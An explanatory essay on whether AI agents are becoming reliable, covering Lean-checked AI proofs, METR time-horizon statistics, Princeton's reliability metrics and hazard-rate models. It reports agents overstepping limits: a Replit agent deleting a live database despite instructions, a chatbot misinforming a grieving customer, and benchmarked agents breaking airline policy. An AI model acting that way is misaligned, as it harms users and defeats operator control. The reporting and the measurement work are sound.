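A timeline on the website of Lean, a proof checker, records that an AI system called AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. Although such a system solves only two thirds of the problems, its user can tell which ones remain unsolved, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

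Mathematicians have begun to rely on this kind of checking. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formalised its results in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, published three results with Lean-verified proofs around the same time and held back a fourth because its check hadn't finished.

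The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that it came with a four-page note and no paper.

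By the logic of compounding errors, a text of this length should be hopeless. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal mistake, the chance of there being none would be about one in 24 million. But since the kernel examines every step, it makes no difference how often Claude went wrong on the way. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

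The kernel guarantees that the theorem, exactly as written in the code, follows from Lean's axioms. It doesn't check whether the theorem means what people think it means. If the formal statement had covered only the region where the series that defines the zeta function converges, it would have been easy to prove, because the function has no zeros there. Lean would have accepted the proof, even though the proof wouldn't have addressed the real problem.

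People therefore had to confirm the statement, but they had done most of this work in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. Volunteers then put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code using two independent tools, and found that the two were identical.

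They also had to rule out a fault in the checker. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The checks ran on an exported copy that contained no executable code, in case something in the original files was designed to interfere with the checks.

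*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them and found no errors. Rubinstein had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run the checks, and published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

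None of this required anybody to understand the proof, so mathematicians could be sure the result was true well before they could explain why. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft attempting to explain it in the language of ordinary number theory. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler statements and doesn't fully prove any of them.

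## The case that error rates are falling fast enough

Checking removes errors only where something can recognise a wrong answer, and nothing does that reliably for a business plan or a choice of research topic. People who expect error rates to keep falling think this matters less every month, because the models are making fewer mistakes. In their view, a 75% success rate describes one model on one set of tasks at one date. They expect its successors to do the same tasks almost without fail within a few years, and to succeed 75% of the time on much longer ones.

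### Small gains per step, large gains in length

The formula behind LeCun's pessimism also supports this view. If an agent's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of job it has an even chance of completing grows from about 69 steps to 693. A rise from 75% to 95% looks far larger, but it increases that length only from 2.4 steps to 13.5, less than a factor of six.

An error rate can keep halving long after accuracy has come close to 100%. If developers halve it every seven months, the length of task a model can manage doubles just as often, and anyone who looks only at short tests will think progress has stalled.

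The formula can't show how quickly real agents are improving, though. The most influential measurements of this are METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A scoring program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

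METR finds these lengths by timing skilled professionals as they do the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR records the share of attempts that succeed.

The last stage is to fit a curve. In a 2026 post on its statistical assumptions, METR gives the probability that an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* succeeds at a task of length *t*. It is equivalent to

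1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β to one. The agent has even odds on a task as long as its horizon. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a task twice as long as its horizon, the agent has a 33% chance if β is 1 and a 41% chance if β is 0.5. A computer searches for the *h* and β that make the agent's record of successes and failures most likely. Each task from a large family of similar tasks counts for less, so that no family dominates the result.

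The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

### The horizon for a 75% success rate

Solving the curve for *t* gives the task length at any success rate *p*:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the result is *h*. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 75% it is 1/3.

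Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Setting (1/4)^(1/β) equal to 1/5 and taking logarithms gives 1/β = ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16. The 75% horizon is then (1/3)^1.16, or about 28%, of the 50% horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted in August 2025, lists METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The same calculation puts GPT-5's 75% horizon at about 36 minutes. So GPT-5 was right about three quarters of the time on programming tasks of about half an hour, but it failed at least as often as it succeeded on tasks of more than two hours.

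### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. They attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Some of the gain therefore comes from recovering from mistakes, which the simple formula leaves out.

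In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about three and a half minutes on these tasks, and the later models in the table have much longer horizons. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 date from March 2026, after METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by as much as a quarter.

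| Model | METR added it | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

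METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between August and January, partly because METR had changed the tasks and partly by chance. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons across models, from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024.

Forecasts of the horizon have been both too high and too low. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that it might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was a little over two. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a forecast that was too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the following month, and by March the prediction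 already felt "much too conservative" to Cotra.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold per year, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated the slower trend and projected that models would reach tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the current pace, models would reach that length around the middle of 2027, since it is only about two doublings from a 40-hour week.

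The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

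Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's base models have improved four to ten times faster at predicting text since early 2026 than in the preceding years, but progress on two broad indices of what models can do, one of them METR's, has not sped up to match. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which would affect test scores without changing how well the base model predicts text. If so, better prediction alone is a poor guide to how soon agents will become reliable.

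### A nearly exhausted set of tasks

METR measures the task length at which an agent succeeds half of the time. This requires tasks that the agent often fails, and METR was running out of them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. METR had timed humans on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

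METR's test has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems that Opus 4.6 nearly always solved and Opus 4.5 solved at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

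The human times are also noisy. METR thinks 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

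A model's 50% horizon can also fall when the model improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure can account for such failures only by making the whole curve flatter. METR tried replacing the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. By the formula above, its 75% horizon would have risen from about two hours to more than two and a half. The headline 50% figure could therefore mislead someone who wants to know what an agent can do three quarters of the time, even about which of two agents is better.

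These problems affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time were double its true value, the horizons would be too, but they would still double just as quickly, and each milestone would arrive one doubling later. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

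Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used AI models' results to estimate how hard each task is for the models. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but above that it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the evidence from the models of 2023 and 2024, whose horizons were growing through the range where difficulty hardly rises. It is less of a problem for the more recent growth, which took place in the harder range and was at least as fast. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

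METR responded to the shortage with a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evaluations of public models on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than any in the original set, and some are more open-ended.

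### From 75% to 99%

An operator usually has a particular kind of task in mind and wants to know when an agent will be able to do it dependably. METR's curve gives a rough answer. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a fixed task by 2^β. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86 and the factor is about 1.8. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of three to one, so one doubling raises them to about 5.5 to one, or 84%.

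| Doublings of the horizon | Success rate on the same task | Wait if doubling takes 7 months | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | – | – |
| 1 | 84% | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 91% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 95% | 21 months | 11 months |
| 4 | 97% | 28 months | 14 months |
| 6 | 99% | 42 months | 22 months |

The strongest form of the optimists' argument is that, at the current pace, a task an agent now fails one time in four would fail only one time in a hundred in under two years. But this assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and the curve for Opus 4.6 was flatter. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. On a curve like that, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by only 1.5, so getting from 75% to 99% takes more than eight doublings, or two and a half years at the faster pace and nearly five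 at the slower one.

Some of the flatness may come from the fitting method. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, which brings the two closer together. Either way, an agent's 50% horizon can grow much faster than its reliability on ordinary short tasks.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. By the formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes if its 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, and 21 seconds if it is a tenth. METR also warns that the result would depend much more on the choice of method and on broken tasks. Curves that fit the middle of the data equally well can disagree widely at 99%, and three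 impossible tasks among 228 would be enough to keep a flawless agent below 99%.

METR nevertheless expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have. That is plausible, but METR is extrapolating from the success rates it can measure to the ones that matter most for leaving an agent unsupervised.

### Where the gains are concentrated

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take the person who would normally do it seven to 24 minutes.

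The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and that this should have been the main result. This is a fair objection to the level of performance, but the case for optimism depends on the rate of improvement, which Kwa and colleagues found was similar on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau.

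It is less clear whether the trend extends beyond software. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the chart covers only programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over. Even for AI research, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

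Developers have made the fastest progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so reinforcement learning can reward correct ones. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Errors are therefore falling fastest on tasks where an operator could already catch them with an automatic checker.

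The November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. With no successes yet, there is no trend to extrapolate.

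## The case that average accuracy is the wrong measure

LeCun's formula, the arithmetic of retries and METR's time horizons all start from how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University think an agent's success rate isn't enough to decide whether it should work alone. Two agents can fail equally often, but one might fail on the same tasks every time, warn its user when it is unsure and make only mistakes that are easy to undo, while the other does none of this. In *New Paper*, an essay about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an agent's accuracy, which concerns how often it fails, from its reliability, which concerns the nature of those failures.

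Rabanser and colleagues point to real incidents. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer travelling to a family funeral that the airline accepted claims for its bereavement discount after the trip, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. On a benchmark, either failure would count the same as putting a file in the wrong folder. The researchers argue that their measurements could have exposed such weaknesses before release. This is plausible, but they reached this conclusion in hindsight and didn't test the products.

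### Four dimensions of reliability

The framework comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, whose standards also limit how often the worst failures may happen. It has four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings. Predictability is whether its stated confidence helps a user anticipate failures. Safety, which Rabanser and colleagues define narrowly, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that causes. They divide these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

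The most important consistency metric is outcome consistency. If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task it always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. A task it solves 75% of the time scores (1.5 − 1)², or 0.25. The fixed agent from the earlier example scores 1 and the random agent scores 0.25, although both have a 75% success rate.

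An agent looks more consistent than it is when it is tested over only a few runs, because they can agree by luck. With *K* runs, luck adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score. The random agent would average 0.40 over five runs and 0.50 over three.

Other metrics measure whether the agent took the same kinds of action in each run, whether it took them in the same order, and how much its costs varied. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide the agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate and cap the result at 1.

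To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the agent's success rate. An agent that is right on 55% of the tasks where it reports 90% confidence is badly calibrated. To score calibration, the researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.

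Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The formula compares every success with every failure:

discrimination = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence) / (successes × failures).

Suppose an agent gets three tasks right, with confidences of 95, 90 and 70, and one wrong, with a confidence of 80. If we pair each right task with the wrong one, the right task has the higher confidence in two of the three pairs, so the agent's discrimination is 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5.

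An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. If it is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance (counting ties as half, as is usual). Its operator knows that a quarter of the answers are wrong but can't tell which ones to send to a person.

The overall predictability score is meant to reward both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. This is a version of the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts.

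The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into a single reliability score but leave out safety, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

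### How they tested the agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The second was the part of τ-bench in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so the main results use only the 26 that another team had verified.

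The errors had made the agents look overconfident as well as less capable. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google, part of the Princeton group's public dashboard, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate as 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the verified ones, with calibration rising from 0.56 to 0.77.

In the paper, the team ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where a model allowed it. They also used GPT-4o to write five versions of each prompt in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, they renamed data fields, changed date formats, or made tool calls fail with errors such as timeouts.

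### What they found

The table gives the scores of five of the models, with GAIA first in each cell and the verified τ-bench tasks second.

| Model and release date | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9% / 20.5% | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% / 59.0% | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
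| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33.2% / 60.3% | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% / 79.5% | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% / 80.8% | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.52 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both complete about 80% of the airline tasks, and Gemini is slightly more consistent. But Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a discrimination of 0.72, while Gemini's 0.52 is hardly better than guessing. An operator deciding which cases to send to a person could get some help from GPT-5.5's confidence but practically none from Gemini's.

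Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages results from the two benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while Gemini 3.5 Flash has an accuracy of 80% and a reliability of 0.85. The highest reliability of any agent is 0.87.

The scale exaggerates the contrast, though. An agent that failed every task and always reported zero confidence would get full marks for outcome consistency and predictability, so even a very poor agent can start with a high score. It seems fairer to compare each agent's shortfall from a perfect score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the shortfall in reliability halved, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the failure rate fell by about three quarters. By this comparison, reliability has still improved less than accuracy, but more than "small" suggests.

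Progress was also uneven between the benchmarks. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the success rate on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Over five runs, a score of 0.60 means the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. GPT-5.5's overall reliability is 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are easier to do consistently because they allow a limited set of actions, whereas an agent on the open web can take many routes.

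Agents that choose similar actions in each run often take them in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in which actions it took and 0.61 for consistency in their order. The changing order may not matter to someone who only wants the answer, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, has improved most clearly. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows calibration scores from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.97 for the best agent. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, shows no such trend. On the airline tasks it improved from 0.57 to 0.72 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but on GAIA it fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though calibration improved.

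The overall predictability score hides this problem. An agent that always states its own average success rate *p* scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.81 at a success rate of 75% and 0.91 at 90%, even with no information about individual tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA but would have scored about 0.84 this way. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 on GAIA, above its equivalent figure of 0.77. Some of the measured gain in reliability therefore only reflects higher accuracy, which if anything supports the Princeton group's view that reliability itself has improved little.

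Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* also reports that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. For very weak models, this is partly an effect of the formula. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA, but Haiku mostly fails consistently, while Gemini mostly succeeds. At Haiku's success rate of 12.9%, the lowest score the formula allows is 0.55. Comparisons between models of similar ability are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash was as consistent as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on GAIA, at 0.73, and more consistent on the airline tasks, at 0.73 to 0.66, despite a lower success rate on both.

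Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. But the test of tool failures was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, then, according to the pseudocode in the appendix, retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent would have seen an error in only about 2% of calls. Even so, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.62 for robustness to faults on GAIA. Its successor's perfect score accounts for most of the rise in overall reliability from 0.72 to 0.79.

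Rewording the instructions hurt performance more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 on this test in GAIA, meaning its success rate fell from 46.7% to about 32% when the same questions were written in a casual style. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, a fall from 79% to about 70%. A benchmark with carefully written prompts could therefore noticeably overstate how well an agent will do with real users.

Models now break rules much less often. On the airline tasks, a judging model checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong charges and refunds, missing identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of following the airline's policy. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance score of 0.359, so Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases. The figure was about 6% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most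 common violation.

It is less clear that the remaining violations are mild. Rabanser and colleagues describe most as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average severity was 0.60, a little worse than medium, compared with 0.70 for Haiku. GPT-5.5's average comes from only a handful of violations, so it is weak evidence of how bad a rare failure could be.

### How much weight the results can bear

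Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow slice of what agents do. The choice of benchmark can change which agent looks more reliable. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the airline tasks (0.89 to 0.86) but lower on GAIA (0.79 to 0.84).

Twenty-six tasks are also very few. The dashboard's airline scores seem to come from three runs per task, not the five in the paper, since GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes out of 78 but no whole number out of 130. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.795, which corresponds to mixed results on six tasks. A difference of one task can't establish that either model is more consistent.

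Each benchmark also used a single agent design, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. A different design could produce quite different scores, and the team plans to test commercial ones such as Claude Code. The GAIA design also had flaws. Agents could find the correct answers in an input file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and they failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. The team fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

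The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to read the transcripts and judge how serious each violation was. Rabanser and colleagues concede that GPT-4o has reliability problems in this role and want to check its judgments against human assessments. Until they do, the large fall in violations is more believable than small differences between recent models.

They also had to correct their main consistency metric after readers of the preprint noticed a mistake. The formula divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another that was always smaller, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software set to zero. A task that an agent solved four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint, and averages range from 0.55 to 0.87 in the final version, though that version also includes newer models and the repaired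 GAIA test. Agents are evidently more consistent than the preprint suggested, but the team reports that accuracy is still improving faster than reliability in the newest models.

The choice of metrics and the equal weights are subjective. Rabanser and colleagues reply that they settled the list before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick metrics to suit their hypothesis, and that users can change the weights. Consistency is essential in software that processes refunds but a defect in a brainstorming tool. Adjustable weights are therefore a reasonable answer for an operator with a particular job in mind. But the single reliability score is of limited use, and a claim that it grows slowly depends partly on the metrics and weights chosen.

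A more fundamental objection is that separate measures of reliability will become redundant as models become more capable. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say it holds only at the limit, and that current agents are far from it. The formula for outcome consistency supports them at today's success rates. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so its success rate reveals little about its consistency. At 99%, the score can't fall below 0.96. Even then, the success rate doesn't show whether the failures are typing errors or deleted databases.

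Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before it no longer mattered how it fails. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that rate, and expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that a straight-line projection of their own data predicts perfect reliability in three years.

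METR's curve leads to a similar result for success rates alone. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its original shape, an agent would need about three years to go from 75% to 99.9% on the same task. With the flatter curve that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, it would need more than four years.

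## Do errors accumulate at a constant rate?

The formula p^n gives an agent the same chance of failing at its hundredth step as at its first. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this is called a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it falls during a task, the agent will finish long tasks more often than the formula suggests, and if it rises, less often.

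### An agent with a half-life

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) applied the idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

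This curve fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's own log-logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error, but he judged the fit by eye and called for a formal statistical test.

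If errors accumulate at a constant rate, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks, all of which an agent must get right, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time would also be only about a seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) would divide that length by ten. If these lengths keep doubling every seven months, agents would reach 99% on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

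Human success rates in METR's data didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord pointed out that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same curve.

### A hazard rate that seems to fall

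In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* to Ord's model. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

0.5^((t/h)^k).

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans. With these values, each time the elapsed working time doubles, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter for most models and about a third for humans.

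The analysis changed Ord's mind, as *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as one without it, but Ord was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, though their *k* had hardly changed.

A falling hazard rate is good news for tasks longer than the 50% horizon and bad news for shorter ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Solving the Weibull formula for a 99% success rate gives

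t = h × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k).

The bracket is about 0.0145. If *k* is 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times 16 hours, or 14 minutes. If *k* is 0.6, the bracket is raised to the power of 1.67, which gives 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is 50 seconds.

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a quite different answer. The table compares the curves for this agent, with the log-logistic curve set to match the Weibull curve's slope at the 50% point.

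| Task length | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 98.9% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 4 minutes |

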